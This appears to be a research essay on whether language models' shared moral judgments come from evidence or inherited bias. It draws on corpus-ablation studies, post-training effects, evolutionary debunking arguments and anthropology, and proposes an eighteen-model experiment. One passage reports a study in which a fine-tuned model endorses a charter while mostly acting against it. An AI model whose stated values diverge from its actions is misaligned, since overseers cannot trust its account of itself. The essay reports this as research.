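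In a related experiment, training on documents about animal welfare also made a model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. The reverse seems likely, so a model could regain some of its concern for animals from stories about mistreated children. Researchers could measure how much by training a model on the fourth version of the corpus, which contains neither facts nor verdicts about animals.

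Reactions may be the hardest moral text to remove because they need not state an opinion. A bystander might only look away from the fallen horse, or laugh. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn a belief from such reactions. They wrote replies to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone who held a particular belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable or unlovable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

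After training on these replies, all ten models tested shifted towards the belief on other kinds of question, such as how they would explain an event or cope with it. They chose answers that fitted the belief about 17% of the time before training, and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterwards. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect.

Wu and colleagues then rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each reply, and trained models on only the half where it was harder to infer. The belief still spread to other kinds of question, but the overall shift was about four points smaller. When they presented the sentences as somebody else's thoughts or as examples on a worksheet, between half and four-fifths of the effect remained.

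These were beliefs about the self rather than moral verdicts. The researchers also fine-tuned finished models on concentrated sets of replies, and reactions scattered through a huge pretraining corpus might have less effect. But the result suggests that having readers check for remaining verdicts would not be enough, since models can learn from cues that readers find hard to interpret.

A test of whether editing has removed the verdict could use pairs of accounts, one by a witness who blamed the carter and one by a witness who defended him. After editing, both accounts should contain the same facts. If a classifier can still identify which witness wrote each account, some of the verdict remains. Checking only whether the original verdict is predictable from the edited text wouldn't be enough, because good evidence also makes a verdict predictable.

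### Deleting or rewriting

Researchers could delete a passage that mixes facts and moral verdicts or have a language model rewrite it. Deletion loses evidence, while rewriting may add the rewriting model's values. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared the two on a small pretraining corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the trained model's social bias. Having Llama-3.3-70B rewrite them reduced it surprisingly little, and the paper suggests that Llama may have introduced its own biases.

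In a control from that study, deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt general performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus does not fully explain the drop in bias. An animal ablation should have a similar control, in which researchers delete an equal amount of text on an unrelated subject.

The choice of model to write the documents can strongly affect the results. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same templates to three models, the documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7% on the animal test, compared with 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two members of a pair should therefore have different rewriters, and people should do some of the rewriting as a check.

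Reversing verdicts is likely to produce a clearer result than deleting moral text, but part of that result would come from what the new text teaches. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to choose the 2.5% of examples in a fine-tuning set estimated to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects in four models, but rewriting their answers had strong effects in both directions.

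Pretraining on the fifth version of the animal corpus would directly reward a model for predicting praise after a description of cruelty, so even a model that had originally learned from evidence might approve of the carter. If both models still condemned cruelty, that would be strong evidence that they used the facts, but approval would be only weak evidence of inherited bias.

Researchers could make approval more informative by reversing 10%, 25% and 50% of the verdicts in separate runs. A model that repeats the most common verdict should change its answer when about half the verdicts are reversed, while one that also relies on facts should keep its original answer beyond that point. They could also reverse verdicts only for horses and dogs, then ask the model about goats. *CounterMoral* (2026) offers a way to try out reversals that requires fewer resources, with more than 1,200 templates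 for editing a trained model's moral judgment of a particular action. Such edits can show how easily a judgment changes, but not where the model learned it.

### What base models already contain

Researchers also need to know how much of a model's moral judgment comes from pretraining. Comparing base models with post-trained ones is a good way to find out.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* made this comparison in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each kind of moral concern, such as care or loyalty, the researchers averaged a model's activations over scenarios about that concern and subtracted the average for other scenarios, which gave a direction in the model's activation space. They then measured how far unfamiliar Reddit posts lay along each direction. The positions matched the moral concerns that human readers had identified in the posts, and base models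 already had this structure.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3, through 25 stages of pretraining and post-training. A simple classifier could detect moral content in its activations perfectly at every stage. Post-training rotated the part of the internal space that represents morality by about 40 degrees but left that part's structure intact.

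Base models can also give moral judgments with a suitable elicitation method. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), four base models labelled short moral claims as true or false without human labels. The method starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly changes them so that each label is easier for the model to predict from the others and no two labels contradict each other. On 2,024 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, all four models matched the human answers at least 81% of the time, including one that had scored barely above chance when asked directly.

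The method worked less well on utilitarian comparisons, where the smaller Llama model rose only from 52% to 60%, but it reduced social bias. On questions about whether various groups of people have particular human rights, the base models gave biased answers 12% of the time, the chatbots 10%, and the base models with their self-consistent labels 4%.

These results make it unlikely that post-training alone explains why models agree on everyday morality. But they don't separate moral evidence from inherited bias. The answer key for the everyday judgments came from crowd workers, and a prejudice found throughout a corpus would also produce consistent, predictable labels.

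### Representing a distinction is not endorsing a verdict

These internal structures also should not be treated as moral views. To predict text well, a model has to continue both a sermon against cockfighting and an advertisement for a cockfight, so it needs to represent the difference between cruelty and kindness whichever one its own answers favour. A classifier could find that difference in a model whose answers favour cruelty, just as a historian can tell what a Victorian preacher would have condemned without agreeing with him.

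Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, investigated which parts of a model produce a moral verdict. They used 227 pairs of short phrases that differed by only a few words. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, or in ways that did not involve judging anyone's conduct.

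In each of 14 models, researchers looked for the attention heads that most changed moral answers. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect when the model judged a rude remark or a risky shortcut as when it judged a theft, so they were not specific to morality. Many of the finer internal features that had seemed to represent morality responded mainly to the word "morally" in the prompt.

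The models could still tell the subjects apart. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the same standard as the human annotators for 81% to 92% of prompts. But removing the internal direction that carried this information reduced the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. Recognising that a question is moral therefore seems to contribute little to how a model answers it.

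For the animal experiment, the researchers need the probabilities that the model gives to "wrong" and "acceptable". A classifier's success at separating cruel acts from kind ones is not a good measure of the result, because it would probably succeed in all five versions.

### How post-training narrows the answers

Post-training can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe the standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving far from its base version. For a choice between two answers, the ideal result of this training is

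log-odds after training = log-odds before training + β × (reward for "wrong" − reward for "acceptable")

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two base models are undecided about a case, and the rewards in both companies' training differ by only 0.1 in favour of "wrong". If β is 10, each model will answer "wrong" 73% of the time, and if they answer independently they will agree 61% of the time. If β is 50, each will answer "wrong" more than 99% of the time and they will agree about 99% of the time. Two groups of raters who lean slightly the same way could produce assistants that almost never disagree.

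Dierking and colleagues tested this narrowing on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained separate copies of three models to favour each side. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. Training them only to identify which side each answer belonged to restored much of their ability to argue for or choose the other side.

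An assistant that can't present the case for the other side may have lost access to it in post-training, so its failure doesn't show that the pretraining text lacked that case.

Post-training can change a model's moral answers even when it isn't meant to. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model already trained on documents about compassion for animals, which scored 60% on 30 English questions about animals. It scored 36% after training on general helpful replies, but 65% after the same amount of training on computer code instead. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's earlier experiment, the advantage of compassionate reports over questions and answers disappeared after 5,000 ordinary training examples.

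### Crossing base models with post-training recipes

Seawell and colleagues gave one base model several kinds of post-training, while Tice and colleagues gave several base models the same kind. To find out which stage of training makes models agree, researchers could combine the two approaches by giving every base model every kind of post-training.

Suppose they trained four base models on disjoint corpora and prepared four recipes: minimal instruction-following, computer code, general helpfulness, and safety training based on written principles. This would produce 16 assistants and 120 possible pairs. The recipes should not share a judge, as they would if Claude scored the replies in all of them, as it did for talkie. The pairs would fall into three groups:

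| Pairs of assistants | Number of pairs | What high agreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, different recipes | 24 | Pretraining makes them agree |
| Different base models, same recipe | 24 | Post-training makes them agree |
| Different base models and different recipes | 72 | Neither a shared corpus nor a shared recipe is necessary |

The comparison between groups matters more than any single figure. If pairs with the same recipe agreed 95% of the time and pairs that shared nothing agreed 70% of the time, the recipe would account for much of the agreement. If all three groups agreed about equally often, researchers would have to look for something that all 16 assistants share. They should also include the four base models to see what each recipe changed.

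The effect of post-training may depend on the base model. For example, Minder and colleagues' reflections helped most when post-training used the same voice. A post-training recipe might also make one base model condemn cruelty to animals but have no effect on another that had not been trained on the relevant facts. Testing every combination of base model and recipe would reveal this interaction, which varying one stage at a time could miss.

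Researchers should also test what the assistants do, since their actions may not match their stated views. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, the researchers changed 164 of the assignments to favour profit over the charter. That model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the first one. Similarly, two assistants could agree that beating a horse is wrong but give very different advice to a carter whose delivery is late.

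## What all human-written corpora still have in common

Every design described so far trains models on text that people wrote, so no split of the corpus can remove what all human writers share. Even if one model learned only from Greek and Latin texts and another only from early Chinese ones, the writers in both corpora would have had bodies that felt pain, children who needed years of care, and neighbours who might cheat them. If both models condemned a son who let his parents starve, they might agree because evolution had given the writers similar feelings about their families.

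### Street's evolutionary argument

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution's influence on human values is a serious problem for moral realism. The target is the belief in stance-independent truths about value, which would hold whatever attitudes people had, even after reflection. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
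2. A realist must either deny or accept that this influence has some connection to stance-independent truths about value.
3. If the realist denies it, most of people's values are probably mistaken, unless selection pushed them towards the truth by luck.
4. If the realist accepts it, the realist must claim that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths. But there is a better scientific explanation that doesn't mention them.
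5. Realism therefore has no acceptable account of how human values relate to the truth.

To support the first premise, Street points to judgements that people make almost everywhere, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. The opposite judgement is conceivable, but anyone who lived by it would have left few descendants. Evolution influences moral opinions indirectly, through inherited, unreflective tendencies, such as an urge to protect one's young, that shape the opinions people later form. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and if humans had evolved in the same way, human morality would presumably look different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

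Street illustrates the third premise with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist might reply that reflection can correct the course, as a compass would. Street answers that people can only test their moral judgements against other moral judgements, so if evolution distorted nearly all of them, reflection is distorted too.

The fourth premise compares two explanations of why parents think they should care for their children. On the "tracking" account, the judgement is true, and recognising its truth helped our ancestors. On the "adaptive link" account, ancestors who made the judgement looked after their children, so more of those children survived. The second explanation doesn't depend on whether the judgement is true. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

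Street adds that other strong influences on values could raise the same problem. Pretraining is a natural candidate, because the penalty for prediction errors can explain a model's verdicts without assuming they are true. The models could still be right if their training text recorded good evidence, but that depends on whether the people who wrote it could recognise what mattered morally.

### Realist replies

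Some realists defend the tracking account directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Others say that wrongness is itself a natural fact, perhaps a kind of harm, which people could have evolved to notice much as they evolved to notice predators. Street replies that these realists still have to explain how evolution led people to the right natural fact, since they must hold that wrongness would be the same fact even if people had cared about something else entirely.

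*Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already face. It considers what follows if a normative claim is true and what follows if it is false, and concludes that realists have a tenable answer in both cases. For example, if pain really is bad, a process that led animals to avoid it gave their descendants a true belief, even if the belief's truth played no part in the process.

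Pain is the realist's most natural example, but Street notes that some patients report the same sensation after certain drugs or operations but no longer mind it. If the sensation is bad only when the patient minds it, its badness depends partly on an attitude. A realist could accept this and treat the patient's dislike as one of the facts that make the pain bad, whatever anyone judges about it.

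Another reply is that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a Harvard course handout from 2011, describes the common response that if evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief. Many philosophers find the second conclusion absurd because it would make what people have reason to believe depend on their attitudes. Street thinks the dilemma probably extends to reasons for belief, so this reply will persuade only those who find that conclusion unacceptable.

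If these replies succeed, they defend realism against Street's argument, but they don't make agreement evidence for realism. Agreement would be evidence only if evolution would not have led us to expect it.

### The direction of moral change

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, finds such agreement in the spread of liberal values, by which he means moral equality, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Many societies once accepted slavery, but every country now outlaws it.

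Huemer argues that natural selection can't explain the shift toward liberal values. If these values had always helped people leave more descendants, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never did, selection explains only the older values, and a liberal realist can accept that this discredits them. If they began to help recently, the change still came too fast, because there is no sign that American racists suddenly started having fewer children in the 1960s. Random cultural drift also seems an unlikely explanation, since attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women's votes all moved in the same direction for centuries.

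Huemer's own explanation is that some people in each generation can see slightly beyond the errors of their society. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism, and later reformers could build on his position. On this account, if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, then its abolition was predictable, and its injustice did not have to act physically on anyone's brain. The disputed premise is that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Huemer defends it by comparing ethics with mathematics, where people also know facts that don't cause anything.

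Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that anti-realism explains the same history better. One reason to agree is that people in the countries that abolished slavery read one another's pamphlets, and their governments signed treaties with one another, so the countries are not independent cases (Galton's problem). Another is that trade and travel made cooperation with strangers more valuable, which could have widened people's sympathies without anyone discovering a moral truth. The trade explanation works less well for women's suffrage or the end of judicial torture, so it is still fair to ask why so many attitudes changed together.

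A time-locked model could test part of Huemer's account. If reformers moved beyond the views of their time by reasoning, a capable model trained only on text from before 1800 should move towards liberal views more easily than away from them when it considers equally well-made arguments on both sides. Existing time-locked models are probably too weak for this test. Even a clear result would show only that premises common in the eighteenth century support liberal conclusions, which an anti-realist can accept.

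### Cooperation in 60 societies

The widest evidence of moral agreement across societies comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to predict that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour, such as returning favours and respecting other people's property.

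Curry and colleagues searched a large archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of societies by researchers who have lived in them. To limit Galton's problem, they used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world, though they acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem completely. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of material and work by a trained ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language.

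The search produced 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two authors read them all and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs they had marked as relevant. Agreement beyond chance was moderate (kappa = 0.58), and the coders then discussed their differences until they agreed. Of the 962 moral judgements in the final set, 961 were favourable.

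| Behaviour | Societies with a favourable judgement, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Bravery | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other paragraphs in the archive showed that people in Chuuk valued respect for property. The count for dividing resources is low partly because the coders used a strict definition that left out general praise for sharing. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to show more of the seven values, so many of the gaps are probably due to missing information.

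The 961 favourable judgements are impressive, but the method made favourable results likely. A bare mention of "property rights" counted as approval, and one of the examples of helping family was "being a loving mother", which already expresses approval. The judgements also had a common source in ethnographers, trained outsiders who may have noticed and described the values they expected to find.

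People who agree that these behaviours are good may also disagree about what to do when the behaviours conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow righteousness over his father. Both could approve of family loyalty and of property. It would be more surprising for models trained on isolated corpora to agree about such conflicts than to agree that theft is bad.

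Some moral rules also seem to have little to do with cooperation. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, cite the Indian norm against killing cows. The psychologist Paul Bloom mentions sexual morality and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues reply that many of these rules may turn out to serve cooperation. Rules about the dead, for instance, may do so because corpses spread disease. But if almost any rule can count as cooperative after the fact, the theory becomes hard to test.

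### A shared problem as a third explanation

The theory suggests that isolated societies may agree on a verdict because they faced the same practical problem and found the same solution. This is a third explanation, besides the possibilities that they inherited the verdict from a common ancestor or recognised a stance-independent truth.

Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest. Helping costs the helper 2 units of effort and gives the other farmer 5, so each gains 3 in a year when both help. A farmer who takes help and gives none gains 5 that year, but the neighbour never helps again. If δ is the probability that the two farm side by side for another year, helping is the better choice when

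3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4

The left side is the total a farmer can expect from helping every year. The same calculation applies in Greece and China, so people in both places could come to condemn neighbours who don't return help, even if neither group had heard of the other. The calculation doesn't show that refusing to return help is wrong.

A shared problem can lead people to good moral evidence. Farmers in two separate societies would see what happened to families whose neighbours abandoned them, and might write about it. A shared problem can also lead separate societies to the same bias. Every army has to deal with desertion, so two empires that never met might both flog deserters, and writers in each might call it just. Curry and colleagues expect people to approve of harm that serves cooperation, including punishment. Models trained on the two literatures could then both favour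 flogging, whether or not it was right, even if the literatures had no documents or ancestor in common.

The three explanations predict somewhat different patterns of moral agreement. If societies inherited their moral judgments, agreement should follow historical links. If they faced a shared problem, agreement should follow circumstances, so that unrelated fishing villages whose members share nets agree more with each other than with their inland relatives. If people can recognise stance-independent moral truths, some agreement should survive even where circumstances and interests differ. A realist who identifies moral facts with facts about what makes cooperation work would treat the last two explanations as one.

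### Agents trained without human text

Researchers can remove human writing altogether by training agents in a simulated world. The agents begin with no language and no record of human opinion, and learn by trial and error which actions bring reward.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put agents on a grid where they collected berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 time steps, when it reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay made it hard for an agent to work out which berry had poisoned it.

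Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the agent it hit. One condition had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry changed how an agent looked to the others, and anyone who hit a marked agent with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In a third, eating one particular harmless berry also marked an agent, a taboo that Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule".

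The taboo on poisonous berries helped the agents because punishment came long before the poison took effect. When the silly rule was added, agents learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably, apparently because they had more practice, and they did better still in the middle stages of training.

Suppose eating either of two berries is taboo, but only one is poisonous. An agent that hasn't worked out what the poison does can't tell which taboo is useful. If ten separately trained populations all learned to avoid both berries, an observer who took their agreement as evidence of harm would wrongly conclude that both are harmful.

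The experiment also contains many human choices. Köster and colleagues wrote both taboos into the environment, so they did not study where rules come from. They also made punishment profitable. If hitting a marked agent had earned 10 points instead of 35, the punisher would have lost a net 10 points each time, and the agents would have had little reason to enforce either taboo.

A second experiment shows how much such choices can matter. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained two types of agent in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One received rewards only for the task, while the other also received rewards for behaviour that reflected three principles behind human social norms, such as making outcomes predictable. The second type coordinated about as well as a language model that followed the same norms, while the first did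 poorly. The norms appeared only when the designers rewarded them, at least in this game.

The designer's rewards therefore have the same role as reproductive success in Street's argument. If simulated agents all learn not to steal, the rewards alone may explain why. Researchers could reduce their own influence by generating thousands of worlds at random and counting how often each norm appears. They could also test Street's alternatives to human evolution, for example by rewarding agents for the success of the whole colony, as in social insects. A norm that appeared in nearly all these worlds would not depend on the details of human nature. But someone would still have to choose the range of worlds, and if most of them required agents to rely on one another, most would produce cooperation.

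### Why cooperation is not yet a moral judgement

Even if cooperation appeared in every world, the agents might have no moral views. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, describe a theory by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes that divides human norms into compliance (behaving in ways that win approval), enforcement (rewarding or punishing others) and commentary (using language to judge what is appropriate). The berry-eating agents learned to comply and enforce but had no commentary. Bloom makes a similar point about rats and dogs, which cooperate but presumably have no notion of right and wrong.

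*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm for some further reason, such as fear of punishment, from treating compliance as an end in itself. It suggests measuring the difference by how strongly compliance depends on outside rewards. Researchers could switch off the punishing beam and let the agents keep learning. If the agents soon went back to eating the harmless berry, they had avoided it only because of the punishment. But if they kept avoiding it, that wouldn't show that they treated compliance as an end in itself, because they might simply not have tried the berry again.

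These agents would be easier to compare with language models if they could say what they thought of theft, but teaching them English would bring back the human moral judgments the experiment was meant to exclude. If the agents developed their own language, researchers would have to decide which of its signals meant "wrong", and would probably base that decision on human ideas of what deserves condemnation.

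### Two readings of agreement that survives

Models trained on isolated literatures might still agree on many moral questions after researchers have removed every common source they can find except human authorship. An anti-realist need not treat that remaining source as a contaminant. On one view that Street describes, a moral judgement is true for a person if they would still hold it after testing all their values against one another. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is still mistaken on this view if that opinion conflicts with values they hold more deeply. Agreement between isolated literatures would then be useful evidence of which values nearly everyone holds deeply, but it would provide little evidence about what creatures with very different attitudes ought to do.

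Separate societies can agree because they share an error, though a realist can also see the same agreement as independent discovery. For example, people in many societies believed that the Earth stood still because they all observed the sky from its surface. If moral truths are stance-independent, all of humanity could be wrong about them in a similar way, and human-written corpora might not reveal the error.

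The verdict on the son who let his parents starve is weak evidence for either reading, since evolution and the need for cooperation would both lead people to condemn him whether or not there are stance-independent truths. Agreement that an enemy's children matter as much as one's own would be stronger evidence for realism, because natural selection and group loyalty both incline people to favour their own. So would agreement that it is wrong to beat a carter's fallen horse, which can't return a favour. Anti-realists could still explain both verdicts by saying that sympathy evolved for people's own children, and that reflection and the wish to be consistent extended it to anyone who suffers in a similar way.

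## A combined experiment and how to read its results

Suppose models trained on isolated literatures all condemn a carter who beats a fallen horse. Their agreement could still come from similar post-training, the way researchers built them, or luck. One experiment could test these possibilities together by varying the corpus, the post-training and the random starting point. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

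### Eighteen models

Researchers would train three models from scratch on each of three existing corpora: English from before 1914, Polish from 1800 to 1918, and Classical Chinese from before 1840. The three models for each corpus would differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training text. Researchers would then post-train each of the nine base models in two different ways, producing 18 assistants.

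The English and Polish corpora are more closely connected to each other than to the Chinese corpus. English and Polish authors read the same scriptures and many of the same novels in translation, while Chinese authors before 1840 had much less contact with these works. If English and Chinese models agree on moral questions as much as English and Polish models do, borrowing would be a poor explanation for the agreement.

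The plain post-training recipe would teach a model to answer questions using examples from its own corpus, such as encyclopedia entries and letter-writing manuals, with any moral advice removed. The shared recipe would add replies based on one written set of principles, which people would translate into all three languages. Models that agree only after the shared recipe probably agree because of it.

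Both recipes should rely on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that this stage sets most of a model's values and that later stages usually preserve them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on survey questions that divide groups such as Democrats and Republicans, varying the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mix of answers removed a model's existing preference, but a common method based on comparing replies left most of it in place.

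In the same study, student models picked up a teacher model's preferences from its answers to ordinary tasks, so one chatbot should not write the plain recipe for all three languages.

Testing only the base models would avoid these problems, but it might miss real differences. When Minder and colleagues tested their models' values before post-training, the models trained on moral reflections scored 52.1% and the ordinary models scored 49.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared after post-training.

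The 18 assistants form 153 pairs:

| Pairs of assistants | Both plain | Both shared | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | none | none | 9 |
| Same corpus, different seeds | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Different corpora | 27 | 27 | 54 |

The main comparison is in the "both plain" column, where no recipe gives models from different corpora the same moral text.

### What researchers can and cannot hold equal

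Researchers can give all nine base models the same architecture, number of parameters and training compute. They can also limit every corpus to the size of the smallest and train each model for the same number of passes over its corpus.

Equal size is hard to define across languages. A Classical Chinese character often carries as much meaning as an English word, so equal numbers of characters would give the Chinese models more content. One solution is to translate a sample of text into all three languages and scale the corpora by the relative lengths of the translations.

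The two corpora would still differ in other ways. The Chinese collection contains much Buddhist and Daoist scripture, and nearly all of the English collection comes from one university's library. The English text has scanning errors. The Chinese text has punctuation that twentieth-century editors added, and Liu found that automatic conversion between scripts had put the wrong character in thousands of places. The corpora also end at different dates.

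These differences would tend to make models from different corpora disagree, so they make a loss of agreement harder to interpret than continued agreement. Yakura and colleagues similarly note that no available model differs from a historical model only in its cutoff date. Researchers can at least measure and report these differences.

The post-training must also be small. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens of training. Liu's largest Chinese model processed only about 5.9 billion tokens in its whole pretraining, so that much post-training could outweigh what it had learned from its corpus. Luo and colleagues post-trained TypewriterLM on only 1,030 examples, but it was significantly worse than talkie at following instructions. A few thousand examples might be a reasonable compromise.

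### Questions and registered predictions

The test could have 400 moral questions, 200 questions about conventions, and 200 questions about basic facts. A convention might be the colour mourners wear, which is white in the Chinese corpus and usually black in the other two. Answers about conventions should change with the corpus, while answers about basic facts should stay the same.

The moral cases should be short, since models of this size lose track of details. In one sample, the larger of Kocur's Polish models gave two incompatible population figures three lines apart. The cases should also use wording that a reader from each period would understand. Yakura and colleagues started with about 420 candidate survey questions and a ranked pool of 44 more, and only 41 passed their screening. For example, they replaced "the birth control movement" with a plain description of married couples limiting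 the number of their children.

Researchers would ask each moral question three times: on its own, after a short factual report about the act, and after an unrelated report of the same length. The models trained on the three corpora would all get the same reports, each in the language of its corpus. If the models agree more after the factual report than in the other two cases, their corpora may have differed mainly in the facts they contained.

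The researchers should publish their questions, prompts, predictions and method of analysis before training the models, because small choices can change the result. When Yakura and colleagues ended a prompt with "because", talkie repeated its verdict as its reason, but it didn't when the prompt ended with "The reason is that". A team that hadn't chosen its prompt in advance could try ten and pick the one that made the models agree.

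The registration should also say which results on the conventions and facts would count as a failed experiment.

### The survival ratio

The main result would be a survival ratio:

survival ratio = excess agreement between models from different corpora / excess agreement between models from the same corpus

Excess agreement here is Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier, which measures agreement beyond chance. A ratio of 1 means changing the corpus makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 means models trained on different corpora agree only as often as chance would predict.

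Dividing by same-corpus agreement is necessary because even models trained on identical text differ. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models that differed only in their seeds. The models became more alike early in training, when they were learning how common each word is, and then diverged as they began to use context. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Adjectives varied more between seeds than words such as "the", which is a concern because "wrong" and "acceptable" are adjectives.

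A simple model shows what the ratio measures. Suppose a model's leaning on each question is the sum of *a*, which is common to all the corpora, *b*, which is specific to its corpus, and *e*, an accident of its training run. If these parts are unrelated, two models from the same corpus share *a* and *b*, while two from different corpora share only *a*. The ratio is then

Var(*a*) / (Var(*a*) + Var(*b*))

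where Var is the variance across questions. The accidents drop out, so the ratio estimates how much of the models' stable judgment doesn't depend on the corpus. This is exact for covariances and only approximate for kappa.

With invented numbers, the results under the plain recipe might be:

| Questions | Same corpus | Different corpora | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
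| Moral questions | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Conventions | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The moral ratio is a little over halfway from conventions to facts. One might conclude that every moral judgment is partly custom, but the average could also hide very different kinds of question. Suppose the researchers had written 80 questions of each of five types, again with invented results:

| Type of moral question | Same corpus | Different corpora | Survival ratio |
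|---|---|---|---|
| Wanton cruelty | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Theft and cheating | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Family against strangers | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Punishment and obedience | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Sex, food and the dead | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The columns still average 0.70 and 0.35, but the results for cruelty now resemble those for a fact, and the results for burial customs resemble those for mourning colours. The overall ratio of 0.5 describes none of the five types well.

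Each type of question needs some acts that most people would condemn and some they would excuse. The cruelty questions could include a boy who drowns kittens for fun and a miller who drowns the rats in his grain.

The ratio is also unreliable when same-corpus agreement is low. If same-corpus agreement were 0.05, a change of 0.03 in cross-corpus agreement would move the ratio by 0.6. Researchers could preregister a minimum, such as 0.4, and report no ratio for question types below it. If one corpus produces less consistent models than the other, researchers can divide cross-corpus agreement by the geometric mean of the two same-corpus figures. With 0.81 for English and 0.49 for Chinese, the divisor would be √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.63.

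### What each result would support

| Result | Reading it supports | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement survives on every type of question | Separate bodies of text lead models to the same moral views | The writers shared biases from human nature or similar circumstances, or the models' common design favours the same answers |
| It survives only for a core, such as wanton cruelty | A few judgments have wide support, and the rest depend on the corpus | The other questions were too hard for small models |
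| It appears only after models receive the same facts | The corpora contain similar principles but different information | The models followed the tone of the report |
| It returns only after shared post-training | Similar company standards could make commercial assistants agree | The recipe helped models express views they had already learned |
| It collapses, even with the same facts and recipe | Agreement depended on shared pretraining text | The shared text contained good evidence that the separate corpora lack, or differences in quality and subject made the models disagree |

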